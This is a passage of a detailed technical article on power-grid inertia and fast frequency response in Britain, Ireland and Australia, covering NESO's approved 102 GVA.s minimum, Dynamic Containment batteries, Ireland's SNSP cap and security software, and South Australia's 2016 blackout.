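NESO's consultation drew only seven responses. The industry panel that oversees the security standard backed the proposal by four votes to none, with three abstentions. Ofgem's own consultation then drew 15 responses, which Bell counts as six in favour and nine against. The Electricity Storage Network, an industry group run by Regen, was among the supporters. Its members include businesses that stand to gain from more battery contracts.

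Objectors were particularly worried about regional differences. NESO's model, like the formula, treats Britain as a single point, but relays in a region with little inertia could trip even if the national average stayed within the limit. Bell thinks a single-point model is a reasonable first pass if the modellers make cautious allowances for local effects. He couldn't tell from NESO's publications whether they had.

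NESO replied that regional inertia was outside the immediate scope of the report, and promised an industry workshop and continued monitoring. It found no link between national inertia and the 2024 oscillations in Scotland, though it accepted that a loss of local inertia can make such oscillations worse. Much of the objection still stands, because a national minimum does not prevent inertia from falling very low in one region.

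Critics also questioned the data and the checks on it. NESO had hired the consultancy Accenture to examine its work, but Accenture mainly tested whether NESO had followed its own process. Bell thought this added little value. Another consultancy, Industrial System and Control, rebuilt the frequency simulation in different software and got the same curves. That makes a coding error less likely but doesn't show that the estimates of demand inertia or failure rates are right.

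Bell agreed that Britain could reduce inertia without undue risk. When asked whether the figure of once in 23 years was realistic, he wrote, "I find it impossible to answer this question". He pointed out that a battery, unlike a rotor, depends on a sensor and control software, and stops helping once it is empty. Many sites may run the same software and share the same fault. Bell therefore wants NESO to have accurate models of this equipment and a say in how its owners manage software updates.

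Ofgem declined to approve the proposal on 12 December 2025. Its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2025) accepted the general approach but said NESO had not given enough detail to show that it had balanced cost and risk properly. Ofgem asked for better evidence on the simulations and probabilities, a review of the Dynamic Containment market and a new timetable, all by 31 March 2026.

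In its supplementary report, NESO kept the original figures and defended them by pointing to several cautious assumptions. The simulations start at 49.85 Hz, although frequency was above that for 99.4 per cent of the time between January and November 2025, according to figures NESO gave Bell. They also assume that batteries respond as slowly as their contracts allow, and that failures treated as simultaneous happen at the same instant, although they are usually seconds apart. These assumptions make the results safer, but NESO has not calculated by how much in total.

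Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026) approved the full reduction to 102 GVA.s on 28 May 2026, with 110 GVA.s as a stage on the way. NESO must spend at least ten weeks at each stage, instead of the five weeks it first proposed between stages. Before going below 110 GVA.s, it aims to run the grid at between 110 and 120 GVA.s for at least ten hours in total, and to study at least one failure that made frequency change by 0.125 Hz per second or more. It can extend a stage or reverse the change if something unexpected happens.

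Given the notice NESO promised the industry, the 102 GVA.s minimum could not have taken effect before mid-August 2026. Before it goes further, NESO's own criteria also require it to check that any new and unexpected behaviour, such as June's unexplained power movements, is unrelated to lower inertia. Ofgem has waived the 2026 edition of the report, so the next full assessment will be the 2027 edition.

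### Paying for inertia

When inertia is heading below the minimum, NESO first uses machines it already has under contract. If they are not enough, NESO typically accepts offers through the Balancing Mechanism to start synchronous generators. NESO has to decide this in advance, because a power station that is off needs time to start.

Starting a generator also adds power that the grid may not need, so another generator has to produce less. NESO's cost model assumes a gas power station running at 250 MW, paid £112.50 per megawatt-hour, and a wind farm that reduces its output by the same amount at a cost of £42.50 per megawatt-hour. The two together cost £38,750 an hour. If each gas station stores 4 GVA.s, like the large American generator described earlier, raising the system's inertia from 102 to 120 GVA.s takes five stations and costs about £190,000 an hour. NESO also starts some machines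 to support voltage and gets their inertia as well, which can complicate the choice of station.

Long-term contracts avoid the unwanted power. Zhou's *GB Grid Forming Deployments Experience* lists three rounds of tenders that bought 33.5 GVA.s in total, about a third of the new minimum. The first round bought only synchronous condensers. The second, for Scotland, also included five grid-forming batteries, and the third bought 15 GVA.s from 29 synchronous condensers in England and Wales. The owners are paid to be available. NESO has also proposed an optional service that would pay for inertia only when it is used, without requiring the provider to generate.

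The need for these purchases is growing even as the minimum falls. NESO expects the cost of meeting a 102 GVA.s minimum to rise from £101 million in 2025/26 to £188 million in 2026/27, because fewer synchronous machines will be running for other reasons. The last reduction, from 110 to 102 GVA.s, saves only £28 million a year on the 2025/26 figures. When asked whether that was worth it, NESO replied that the policy was not purely about cost, and that a lower minimum would let it run the grid without starting conventional machines just for their inertia.

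### Minimums in Texas and Ireland

Texas and Ireland have also used inertia minimums, based on different losses. Their figures are older than the British one, and operators revise them as equipment changes.

| System | Minimum | Loss it has to survive | Initial fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, approved 2026 | 102 GVA.s | 1,800 MW | 0.5 Hz per second |
| Texas, late 2010s | 100 GVA.s | 2,750 MW | 0.83 Hz per second |
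| Ireland and Northern Ireland, early 2020s | 23 GVA.s | About 500 MW | 0.54 Hz per second |

Of the three rates, only the British one allows for the inertia of the failed unit. ERCOT accepted a faster fall in frequency because its limit came from the speed of its response service, not from relays on small generators. It planned for the loss of two nuclear units at once. Large customers under contract would disconnect automatically at 59.7 Hz, and relays would start cutting off other customers at 59.3 Hz. At 0.83 Hz per second, frequency crosses that gap in just under half a second, which is about how long the contracted customers took to disconnect, so a faster response would have allowed a lower inertia minimum.

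Ireland's grid is much smaller, so a single interconnector or power station matters more. Its regulators are paying for inertia that doesn't depend on fossil-fuel generation. In March 2026, the SEM Committee's *Low Carbon Inertia Services (LCIS) Procurement Phase 2 Decision Paper* (2026) approved buying a further 14 GVA.s, about three-fifths of the earlier minimum for the whole island.

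## Fast frequency response as automatic action bought in advance

Britain buys its fastest frequency response from batteries through Dynamic Containment, a service that began on 1 October 2020. *A milestone moment* (Relton, 2021) reports that the service faced its first real fault less than a day later, when an interconnector failed while importing 1,000 MW. The first auction had bought only 139 MW of battery response. The batteries responded in under a second, but older kinds of response must have covered most of the loss.

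### From the auction to the battery

NESO calculates how much Dynamic Containment it needs based on expected inertia, possible losses and the other response it already holds. In one of its older examples, NESO had enough other response to survive a loss of 1,260 MW, but the cable from Norway could fail while carrying 1,400 MW, so Dynamic Containment had to cover the difference.

NESO then holds a daily auction to choose providers for each four-hour block of the following day. It buys response to low frequency and response to high frequency separately, and pays providers for being available, whether or not anything fails.

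From then on, each battery measures frequency and adjusts its own output. NESO's *Dynamic Response Services Provider Guidance* (2024) specifies the curve it must follow.

| Deviation from 50 Hz | Share of contracted power |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.015 Hz | None |
| 0.015 to 0.2 Hz | Rises steadily from 0 to 5 per cent |
| 0.2 to 0.5 Hz | Rises steadily from 5 to 100 per cent |
| Over 0.5 Hz | 100 per cent |

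The battery must start to respond within half a second and reach the required output within one second. It must store enough energy to deliver its full contracted power for 15 minutes.

Suppose a battery has sold 50 MW of low-frequency response. At 49.9 Hz, the deviation is 0.1 Hz, so the battery delivers:

5% × (0.1 − 0.015) / (0.2 − 0.015) = 2.3%, or 1.1 MW

At 49.66 Hz, the lowest frequency in the week of 23 June 2026, it delivers:

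5% + 95% × (0.34 − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2) = 49.3%, or 24.7 MW

The deviation is about three times as large, but the battery delivers more than 20 times as much power. The shallow start to the curve saves energy for serious faults.

Fast frequency response has closed-loop authority, within limits that people set in advance. Changing the rules takes months. NESO consulted on its latest changes in November and December 2025, and the first ones took effect on 31 July 2026, according to ESS News' *Ofgem approves rule changes for UK frequency response markets* (2026). NESO can change the volume it buys from one day to the next. It can also send an instruction that disarms a battery without stopping the payments for it.

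NESO uses the same frequency model to plan a day ahead and to check in real time whether it holds enough response. If it needs more at short notice, it can currently use this process to instruct only Mandatory Frequency Response, an older service from large generators. NESO is working on a way to instruct the newer battery services in real time too.

### Dynamic Moderation and Dynamic Regulation

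Dynamic Containment is mainly for sudden large losses. Two related services deal with the smaller, constant imbalances. NESO's *Dynamic Services (DC/DM/DR)* gives the same timings as the 2024 guidance.

| | Containment | Moderation | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts within | 0.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Full output within | 1 second | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| Deviation that calls for full output | 0.5 Hz | 0.2 Hz | 0.2 Hz |
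| Must last at full output | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |

Dynamic Regulation corrects routine frequency deviations. Its output rises steadily with the deviation, so a 50 MW battery delivers about 23 MW at 49.9 Hz, compared with 1.1 MW under Dynamic Containment. Dynamic Moderation is for more volatile periods and delivers most of its response between 0.1 and 0.2 Hz from target.

All three services draw on the same pool of batteries. NESO starts its simulations at 49.85 Hz, assuming that the two everyday services have already used part of their power. If frequency is 49.9 Hz instead, NESO calculates that another 357 MW of response is available.

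### Australia, Texas and the Nordic countries

Other operators also buy response that acts within about a second, but they use different triggers.

| Service | Trigger | Speed | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's one-second markets | Frequency leaves 49.85 to 50.15 Hz | Within 1 second | Small at launch in October 2023, then raised in steps |
| Texas's fast frequency response | 59.85 Hz | 0.25 seconds | Up to 450 MW when introduced in 2022 |
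| Nordic fast frequency reserve | 49.7, 49.6 or 49.5 Hz | 1.3, 1.0 or 0.7 seconds | Up to about 300 MW when introduced in 2020 |

Australia has two markets for fast frequency response, one for when frequency is too low and one for when it is too high. Both buy response that acts before an older service, which takes up to six seconds. Nordic providers choose one of three combinations of trigger frequency and response time, and those with a lower trigger frequency have to act faster. The Nordic operators buy the service only when they expect inertia to be low. A provider there may stop after as little as five seconds, because slower response has taken over by then, while Texas requires providers to keep responding for at least 15 minutes.

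The Texan and Nordic services deliver a fixed response once frequency reaches the trigger. This is simple and very fast, but the response is the same size however far frequency then falls. Dynamic Containment adjusts its response continuously, so its batteries reduce their output as frequency recovers.

### Evidence from British faults

No customers lost supply when three British power station units failed at almost the same time on 14 March 2025. NESO argues that such a fault would probably have caused a major fall in frequency, or even disconnections, before it had the new response services and before protection settings were changed at tens of thousands of small generators. A NESO press release (2026) credits Dynamic Containment and does not mention the changes to protection settings.

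The relays probably mattered a good deal. The grid was storing 276 GVA.s, so losing 1.8 GW at once would make frequency fall at 0.16 Hz per second, fast enough to trip relays with the old setting of 0.125 Hz per second. The real failures were slightly spread out, so the actual rate may have been lower. It also helped that inertia was more than twice the minimum and that frequency was 50.12 Hz just before the fault.

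NESO's simulations of that day vary the inertia and the starting frequency but always include Dynamic Containment, so they don't show what would have happened without it. NESO's simulation of the failures of 9 August 2019 with recent levels of response is a better test. Frequency fell to 48.8 Hz in 2019, but in the simulation it stayed above 49.5 Hz, even when it started at 49.85 Hz. This is good evidence that the present arrangements are stronger, provided the batteries deliver what their contracts require.

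Dynamic Containment was also in use on 22 December 2023, when several units failed together. NESO was holding enough response for the largest single-unit loss but nothing extra for simultaneous failures, and more response would have helped far more than more inertia. In NESO's simulation, frequency falls to about 49.3 Hz at that day's inertia of 172 GVA.s, and only 0.026 Hz lower when inertia is cut to 102 GVA.s.

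NESO can usually buy more response at short notice. In September 2025, it bought an average of about 1,200 MW of Dynamic Containment for low frequency. On the 19th and 20th, it needed over 1,600 MW in some blocks and got all of it, though at a higher price than the monthly average.

The extra 200 to 400 MW of Dynamic Containment that NESO began buying in June 2026, after the unexplained changes in power, is harder to assess. According to NESO's *Operational Transparency Forum* (2026), the aim was to improve steady-state frequency control in the short term.

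Dynamic Containment is an odd choice for that purpose. At 49.8 Hz, an extra 400 MW of it delivers only 20 MW, whereas 400 MW of Dynamic Regulation would deliver all 400. The extra Dynamic Containment delivers about 200 MW at 49.66 Hz, so the purchase does more to limit a large deviation than to keep frequency in its usual range. But it protects Britain better if a power station fails while frequency is already low.

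### Checking that batteries deliver

Providers of Dynamic Containment send NESO 20 readings a second, or 36,000 for each half-hour. NESO uses them to compare each battery's output with the fastest and slowest responses the contract allows. Delivering either too much or too little counts as an error.

An error must last about 0.2 seconds to count. Under the 2024 guidance, a provider keeps its full payment if the largest error is below 3 per cent of the contracted power. Above that, the payment falls steadily to zero at 7 per cent. For a 50 MW battery, a 2.5 MW error halves the payment. The worst half-hour determines the payment for the whole four-hour block. A battery that is unavailable for more than 1.8 seconds in a half-hour earns nothing for that half-hour.

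These rules are strict, but the payments at stake are small. NESO's estimate of £3.2 million a year for an extra 200 MW is about £1.84 per megawatt per hour. At that price, a 50 MW battery that failed during a major fault would lose about £370 for the block. NESO can remove a unit from the market for a serious breach, which is a stronger threat. It has also proposed a new penalty system that distinguishes several levels of poor performance.

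Public evidence on delivery is limited. Bell found that the only direct evidence on Dynamic Containment in NESO's 2025 frequency report was a brief account of one past event. He understood from other work that the service could be extremely effective, and he asked NESO to show how reliable it was in a wide range of conditions.

NESO responded with data from one anonymous battery during a fault in June 2025. The battery followed the fast edge of the permitted range, and NESO says units across the market tend to do the same. When a unit falls short, NESO discusses the reasons with its owner. NESO doesn't say how often units fall short or what share of the contracted power they deliver during faults. One good result can't establish how reliable a whole fleet is, particularly when NESO chose the example. NESO presumably has the data to answer Bell's question, since it collects readings from every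 unit.

### How automatic response can fail

A battery can run out of energy. Our 50 MW battery needs 12.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) to deliver full power for 15 minutes. At 49.66 Hz, the same energy lasts about half an hour, which should be long enough for the control room to bring in reserve after a single failure.

Fast frequency response may not be enough when frequency stays low for a whole evening. Below 49.8 Hz, Dynamic Moderation and Dynamic Regulation are at full output, and their batteries may be empty after 30 and 60 minutes respectively. Response was therefore plausibly running down on the evening of 23 June 2026, as a control room engineer complained, but these figures don't show how much was left.

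An empty battery may need two and a half hours to recharge, because the rules only require it to be able to recover a fifth of its required energy in each half-hour. It recharges by changing its planned output, and it must make that change at least an hour before the half-hour it applies to. A battery that runs out at 14:05 may therefore have to wait until 15:30 to start recharging. If 1,600 MW of Dynamic Containment batteries recharged together at the minimum rate, they would add 160 MW to demand.

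A battery can also measure frequency badly. The contract sets how soon it must respond, but NESO is still working on a standard for how it should measure frequency, and some methods add delay or noise. On a system storing 102 GVA.s, an extra delay of 0.2 seconds after an 1,800 MW loss lets frequency fall by another 0.09 Hz. If the readings a provider sends to NESO contain the same delay, the battery could appear to have responded on time.

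Shared faults are more dangerous than individual ones. Suppose NESO has bought 1,600 MW from 32 batteries of 50 MW each, and each has a 2 per cent chance of failing. On average, NESO loses 32 MW, which it can cover by buying a little extra. If all 32 run the same faulty software, it could lose the full 1,600 MW at once. To take part, batteries must pass tests that include sudden steps and gradual sweeps in frequency. Bell expects thorough testing to catch most such errors but points out that it may miss some.

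Batteries could also push frequency too far the other way, because each responds to a slightly old measurement. Several features of Dynamic Containment reduce this risk. Output falls as the deviation shrinks, NESO penalises excessive delivery, and under the guidance, batteries should take at least half a second to reach full power. NESO also buys response to high frequency, which would counter an overshoot.

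If frequency keeps falling despite all this, relays disconnect customers. NESO reconsiders the volume of Dynamic Containment every day, but the last full review of the disconnection scheme was in 2001. Since then, many small generators have connected to local networks, and a relay that disconnects an area's customers can also disconnect the generators there, which makes the shortage worse. NESO planned to begin a new review in 2026 and expected it to continue into 2027.

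## Ireland's limit on wind and solar and the software that checks it

Ireland and Northern Ireland share a single grid, which EirGrid operates in the south and SONI in the north. Its only links to Britain are direct-current cables, which pass on none of Britain's inertia, so the island relies on its own. The two operators set a minimum for inertia and also allow at most 75 per cent of power to come from inverters at any moment.

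### How the operators calculate the share

The operators call this share system non-synchronous penetration (SNSP). EirGrid and SONI's *System Non-Synchronous Penetration Calculation Update* (2025) defines it as:

SNSP = (non-synchronous generation + battery discharging + imports) / (demand + battery charging + exports)

Suppose demand is 4,000 MW, the cables are exporting 400 MW and the batteries are idle. Wind farms and large solar farms could produce 3,400 MW. The operators estimate the output of small solar installations from their capacity. If that capacity is 500 MW and large solar farms could run at half of theirs, the estimate is 500 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 200 MW. The 0.8 allows for the lower efficiency of small installations.

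SNSP = (3,400 + 200) / (4,000 + 400) = 82%

The cap allows 75 per cent of 4,400 MW, which is 3,300 MW, so the operators have to curtail 300 MW. Synchronous machines supply the other 1,100 MW.

Interconnector flows greatly affect how much wind and solar can run. With another 400 MW of exports, SNSP would be 75 per cent and no curtailment would be needed. If the cables were importing 500 MW instead, the cap would be 3,000 MW and the imports would use 500 MW of it, leaving 2,500 MW for wind and solar.

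EirGrid and SONI accept that SNSP is an approximation. Studies in 2010 found that a high share of wind and imports could threaten the stability of frequency, voltage and synchronous machines, and the operators wanted one simple limit to cover all these risks. But the ratio does not reflect where the wind farms are or the inertia that synchronous condensers add.

### From 50 to 75 per cent

The cap was 50 per cent in 2010. Val Escudero, Ryan and colleagues report in *Enhancing Decision Support Tools in Ireland and Northern Ireland Control Centres* that the operators had raised it in steps to 65 per cent by about 2020. The operators planned to reach 75 per cent by 2021, but a forum post, *Eirgrid raises System Non-Synchronous Penetration limit to 75%* (2022), dates the announcement of that increase to April 2022.

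Better control rooms made the earlier increases possible. From 2014, operators could send instructions to many wind farms at once, and in 2016 a shared energy management system let either control centre run the whole island's grid. Going beyond 65 per cent also required letting frequency change faster after a fault, at up to 1 Hz per second instead of 0.5. Large power stations had to pass tests at the higher rate, and generators and local network companies had to change their protection settings. A trial of the new limit began in June 2020, and the operators made it permanent in May 2023. *Stability Assessment of Low-Inertia Power Systems* (Hurtado, Jafarian and colleagues, 2024) reports that the whole process took more than a decade.

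EirGrid and SONI's *Operational Policy Roadmap 2025-2035* (2025) sets out how the operators relax a limit. Specialists first simulate the grid with the new value. A committee from the two companies then decides whether to allow a trial, which operations staff can suspend at any time. Afterwards the committee can make the change permanent, extend the trial or end it. In Britain, by contrast, NESO needed Ofgem's approval to lower its minimum inertia requirement.

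Trials produce evidence slowly. Between May 2023 and March 2024, the operators tested running Ireland with at least four large conventional units instead of five. According to the Irish Examiner's *EirGrid*, conditions allowed this about 11 per cent of the time, or roughly 800 hours. The worst fault the grid must survive may well not happen in that time. A successful trial therefore shows that everyday operation works, but the evidence that the grid would survive a rare fault still comes mostly from simulation.

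SNSP is one of four limits that apply to the whole island.

| Limit | About 2020 | Early September 2026 | Planned for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum SNSP | 65% | 75% | 95% |
| Minimum number of large units running | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Maximum rate of change of frequency | 0.5 Hz per second | 1 Hz per second | 1 Hz per second |
| Minimum inertia | 23 GVA.s | 28 GVA.s (interim) | 20 GVA.s |

The operators expected to finish trials of an 80 per cent cap in 2025, but EirGrid and SONI's *Weekly Operational Constraints Update* (2026) still gives a cap of 75 per cent for the week beginning 31 August 2026. It mentions one trial, of the new SNSP calculation, which added batteries and small solar installations.

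The inertia minimum has moved in the opposite direction from the plan. One possible reason is that large customers such as data centres can disconnect during a fault, which makes frequency rise. The operators keep the demand and exports that a single fault could remove at or below 900 MW. Losing 900 MW would make frequency rise at 0.98 Hz per second with 23 GVA.s of inertia, but at 0.80 Hz per second with 28 GVA.s. To stay within the limit, the operators may have to cut exports, and every 100 MW cut lowers the wind and solar allowed under the SNSP cap by 75 MW.

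### Simulating 800 faults every five minutes

A fixed cap can't reflect the state of every line and generator, so the operators also simulate the grid's current state. They use the Wind Security Assessment Tool, which began running in Dublin in September 2010, with an all-island version following in November 2012. At first the tool checked only voltage and whether synchronous machines would stay in step. EirGrid added a frequency check in December 2014, according to its *DS3 WSAT Workstream Plan 2016* (2016).

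Every five minutes, the software receives a snapshot of the grid from the energy management system. The snapshot shows which equipment is connected, how power is flowing and what the voltages are. A program called a state estimator produces it by working out the most likely state of the whole network from incomplete measurements. The software then corrects inconsistent data in the snapshot and adds models of how generators and their controls behave.

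It uses this model to simulate about 800 faults, such as the loss of a line, a transformer or a generator. One set of calculations checks voltages and line loading after the grid has settled. Another covers the first seconds after the fault and checks whether frequency stays within limits and whether the synchronous machines stay in step. Two machines lose synchronism if the angle between their rotors grows too large.

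The software can also estimate how much more wind the grid could take. *Safety in Numbers* (Dudurych, Rogers and colleagues, 2012) explains that the software raises wind output in steps and lowers conventional output by the same amount, switching off units that reach their minimum. It repeats the fault tests until one fails. The secure wind level is the last level that passed, less any safety margin. In the paper's example, wind farms were producing 674 MW and could add 140 MW before one fault would have caused an unacceptable change in voltage, so the secure wind level was 814 MW.

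A screen shows the operator any dangerous faults, the remaining margin and suggested preventive measures. In one early case, operators followed a suggestion to reduce a generator's output by 20 MW because a fault could otherwise have made the generator unstable.

In June 2023, the software completed 8,594 runs, and 418 of them (4.9 per cent) found a fault that would have broken a limit. The software allows some safety margin. For example, it flags any rate of change of frequency above 0.9 Hz per second, although the operating limit is 1. A warning means that the grid might not cope if a particular fault occurred, and it gives the operator time to act before anything fails.

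Hurtado and colleagues conclude that the rate of change of frequency was the main constraint. Voltage caused more of the insecure results, 160 compared with 116, but they set the voltage results aside as local problems unrelated to low inertia. That makes sense in a study of inertia, but operators have to deal with voltage problems too.

Faults that would make frequency fall too quickly were most common when wind was low and demand and inertia were high. At such times the interconnectors were often importing heavily, and losing the line between north and south could leave one part of the island short of power. SNSP was probably well below 75 per cent in many of these cases, so keeping to the cap doesn't by itself make the grid secure.

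June has 8,640 five-minute periods, so 46 runs were missing, just under four hours' worth. Hurtado and colleagues don't explain the gaps or say what operators did during them. The energy management system calculates SNSP, inertia and the likely rate of change of frequency separately, so operators could still have applied the limits on them. But they would have had to rely on older simulations to see how individual faults would affect voltage.

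Even a completed run can give wrong results. Val Escudero and colleagues found that the state estimator was sometimes unreliable at lower voltages, and that keeping the models up to date took a lot of skilled work. The simulations also leave out very fast interactions between inverter controls, because modelling them takes too long for real-time use. This gap is serious because those interactions matter more as inverters replace synchronous machines.

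### Looking several hours ahead

Five-minute checks may find a problem too late to fix it by starting a power station. In December 2020, the operators added a function that tests forecast conditions, and the software became the Look-ahead Security Assessment Tool.

As Val Escudero and colleagues describe the design, the software combines the planned generation schedule with forecasts of demand, interconnector flows and planned outages. It builds up to ten cases covering the next 24 hours and updates them every half-hour. If a case fails the fault tests, the software suggests a change, such as a different generation schedule, and retests the case with that change. Operators then have time to alter the real schedule.

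Errors in the forecasts can make a look-ahead result wrong. Hurtado and colleagues studied only the real-time results, so their figures don't show how often the look-ahead warnings were right.

### Who turns the wind farms down

The security software is advisory and has no authority to change the 75 per cent cap, which the operators' committee sets, or to reduce a wind farm's output. The person in the control room decides when to curtail and uses a separate program, the Wind Dispatch Tool, to do it.

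For an island-wide reduction, the operator enters the total wind output required, and the program shares the cut among all controllable wind farms in proportion to their output. If a total of 3,000 MW has to fall by 300 MW, a farm producing 50 MW gets a limit of 45 MW. The operator can check and change these limits before sending them, and an alarm sounds if a farm fails to comply. For a local problem, the operator selects a predefined group of wind and solar farms and enters the reduction needed. The program calculates and sends each farm's limit, according to EirGrid and SONI's *Wind Dispatch Tool Constraint Group Overview* (2024).

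Before 2014, operators had to instruct each wind farm separately. By about 2020 there were more than 250 controllable farms, so the program saved operators a lot of work, though they still decided whether to curtail. The security software checks more faults than a person could.

The operators took the same approach in their plans for a voltage planning tool. It would recommend settings up to 30 hours ahead, but the operator would make the final decision. The design limited the number of operator actions per hour so that the software would not recommend a plan that nobody had time to carry out.

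### How much wind is lost, and why

In 2025, the operators curtailed 2,139 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of wind energy, or 13.4 per cent of what was available, and 12.9 per cent of available solar energy. In Irish usage, "curtailment" means only reductions made for island-wide reasons, and reductions made for local reasons are called "constraint", but the table includes both. The figures come from EirGrid's *Annual Renewable Energy Constraint and Curtailment Report 2025* (2026).

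| Reason recorded | Wind energy lost in 2025 | Share of available wind |
|---|---|---|
| Local network limits | 1,425 GWh | 8.9% |
| Minimum conventional generation or high frequency | 597 GWh | 3.7% |
| SNSP cap | 116 GWh | 0.7% |
| Rate of change of frequency or low inertia | 0.6 GWh | Less than 0.01% |

The SNSP cap accounted for only about 5 per cent of the lost wind energy. One reason is that the rule requiring a minimum number of large units to run often leaves even less room for wind. In the earlier example, the cap left 1,100 MW for synchronous machines. If seven large units had to run and none could go below 170 MW, they would produce at least 1,190 MW, and wind and solar would have to fall to 3,210 MW. Raising the cap would make no difference in that case. *Modelling Renewable Curtailment and Constraints in Ireland's Electricity System* (2026) cites an analysis of dispatch instructions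 from 2020 and 2021 that also found the minimum-units rule to be the main cause of island-wide curtailment.

The share of wind lost across the island was 2.9 per cent in 2016 and peaked at 14.0 per cent in 2024. It fell slightly in 2025 because of a drop in Northern Ireland, where a long outage at a large conventional generator sometimes left more room for renewables. In the Republic, the share rose from 10.1 to 11.4 per cent, then reached 13.2 per cent in the first half of 2026.

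Wind companies have mainly criticised the network and the market rules. In a February article, Wind Energy Ireland (2026), the industry's trade body, blames the losses on a grid that can't carry the power and calls for a national strategy that makes someone accountable for reducing them. Its chief executive, Noel Cunniffe, also says that rules favouring the interconnectors with Britain waste renewable energy (*‘A lot of renewable energy is being wasted’*, The Irish Times, 2026). One way this can happen is that imports use up part of the cap under the SNSP formula.

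The companies could also argue that the operators' limits are too cautious, because the 80 per cent cap is overdue and about 95 per cent of the June 2023 simulations showed no insecure fault, even with safety margins. Those simulations were of a grid already operating under the limits. To show that 80 per cent is safe, the operators would need to publish the same results for a grid running at 80 per cent.

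EirGrid (2026) defended its record in July, citing the lower minimum number of units, the integration of large batteries into the real-time market and its contracts for synchronous condensers. It is also relying on an €18.9 billion investment programme shared with ESB Networks, the local network company. New lines address the largest cause of lost wind, but building them can temporarily increase the losses because existing lines have to be switched off during the work. EirGrid often cannot export the surplus either, because it needs NESO's agreement for the extra trades and Britain's network is frequently congested at the same times.

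## Australia's preparation for running on renewables alone

South Australia, like Ireland, has a lot of wind power and few links to its neighbours. It is at one end of the grid that connects Australia's eastern and southern states. On 28 September 2016, the whole state lost power. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) now wants to be able to run the entire eastern and southern grid without coal or gas for short periods, and much of the preparation deals with weaknesses that the blackout exposed.

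### The blackout of 2016

Just before the failure, South Australia was using about 1,830 MW. Wind farms supplied nearly half of it, imports from Victoria about a third and gas power stations the rest. AEMO's investigation found that tornadoes had brought down three transmission lines, and that the faults made the voltage dip six times in two minutes. AEMO had not known that many wind turbines had a protection setting that limited how many dips they would tolerate in a short period. Nine wind farms together cut their output by 456 MW in under seven seconds. Extra power from Victoria filled the gap until protection equipment disconnected the overloaded interconnector.

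The state was suddenly short of about 900 MW, and frequency fell at roughly 6 Hz per second, or 1 Hz in 0.17 seconds. This was too fast for relays to restore the balance by disconnecting customers, and about 850,000 customers lost power. By the formula for the rate of change of frequency, these figures imply that the rotors were storing only 3.75 GVA.s.

If AEMO had known about the turbine settings, it could have reduced imports as the storm approached, making the loss of the interconnector easier to survive. The following month, the state government ordered AEMO to limit imports so that losing the interconnector would make frequency fall at no more than 3 Hz per second. With the same inertia, this limit would have allowed 450 MW of imports.

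In 2017, the Australian Energy Market Commission, which makes the market's rules, made transmission companies responsible for maintaining minimum levels of inertia and system strength wherever AEMO finds a shortfall. In 2018, the commission tightened the technical standards for new generators.

### Keeping enough synchronous machines running

System strength is the grid's ability to keep a stable voltage waveform at every location, in normal operation and after a disturbance. Protection relays need enough current to detect a short circuit, and grid-following inverters need a steady waveform to track. Synchronous machines help with both. During a fault they deliver several times their normal current, while most inverters can deliver only slightly more than normal without damaging their semiconductors.

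Transmission companies simulate the grid with different combinations of synchronous machines and advise AEMO on which combinations are secure. AEMO turns this advice into constraints in its dispatch software, which sets generators' output every five minutes. Each constraint is an inequality. Suppose a line can carry 500 MW, and that 80 per cent of a wind farm's output and 30 per cent of a gas station's output flow through it:

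0.8 × wind + 0.3 × gas ≤ 500 MW

If the gas station is producing 200 MW, the wind farm can produce at most 550 MW. The software finds the cheapest dispatch that satisfies all the constraints and sends out the results. People decide which constraints apply, but they don't have to approve each reduction in wind output.

The software can't start a power station that is switched off, because Australian generators choose when to run. If they plan to run too few synchronous machines, transmission companies can use units they have under contract. If that isn't enough, AEMO can direct a generator to start, as it has done regularly with gas power stations in South Australia since 2017.

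Directions could also become common in New South Wales, where the Eraring coal power station provides much of the system strength. Transgrid, the state's transmission company, is buying synchronous condensers to replace it. AEMO's *2025 Transition Plan for System Security* (2025) estimates that if Eraring stops running before the condensers are ready, and no contracted units are available, AEMO may have to intervene up to 30 per cent of the time, or about 2,600 hours a year. A single unit directed to produce 100 MW for that long would receive about A$39 million, at an assumed price of A$150 per megawatt-hour. At times, New South Wales might also not have enough large machines left to direct.

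Choosing which generators to direct is complex but not very urgent, since a large power station can need hours to start. Software could help by forecasting the shortfall and comparing the options, while a person still gives the direction.

Synchronous condensers also provide system strength, so they reduce the need for directions. Those fitted with flywheels provide useful inertia as well. South Australia's transmission company, ElectraNet, installed four synchronous condensers in 2021, and AEMO then cut the number of synchronous generators it normally required there from four to two. Owners of gas turbines can get a similar effect by fitting a clutch, which lets the generator spin without the turbine.

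Grid-forming batteries can already control frequency, help to stabilise voltage and provide some aspects of system strength, but it is less certain that they can deliver enough current during a fault. In August, *Grid-forming BESS not yet confirmed for minimum system strength in Australia* (Heynes, 2026) reported that AEMO had not confirmed them for minimum system strength, the most demanding requirement, and was starting a trial of their fault current. *A turning point for grid-forming inverters in Australia's grid transition plan* (Twidell, 2026) reported that by late September AEMO had changed its thinking on whether they could meet this requirement, and called the change a major step because condensers are so expensive. Good results from the trial would be stronger evidence than a change of view, and strong evidence matters here because relays that fail to detect a short circuit endanger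 people and equipment.

### Too little demand

Synchronous generators become difficult to keep running on mild, sunny days, when rooftop solar supplies most of the electricity customers use. Australians call the resulting low demand on the transmission network "minimum system load".

Suppose a state uses 6,000 MW and rooftop solar supplies 4,800 MW, leaving 1,200 MW for all other generators. If the synchronous generators needed for security cannot run below 1,500 MW in total, the state has a surplus of 300 MW. AEMO can try to export it or have batteries store it. As a last resort, network companies can restrict the solar power that homes send to the grid. If condensers replaced four generators that each have a minimum output of 100 MW, the total minimum would fall to 1,100 MW and the surplus would disappear.

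On 31 December 2023, small solar installations in South Australia produced 101.7 per cent of the electricity the state consumed over half an hour, according to AEMO's *Engineering Roadmap FY2025 Priority Actions Report* (2024). Synchronous generators were still running to keep the grid secure, and the state exported the excess. AEMO expects emergency limits on rooftop solar to remain rare if new sources of system security arrive on time. It still wants more capacity to apply such limits, particularly in Queensland, for days when low demand coincides with network failures.

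### What 100 per cent renewables means

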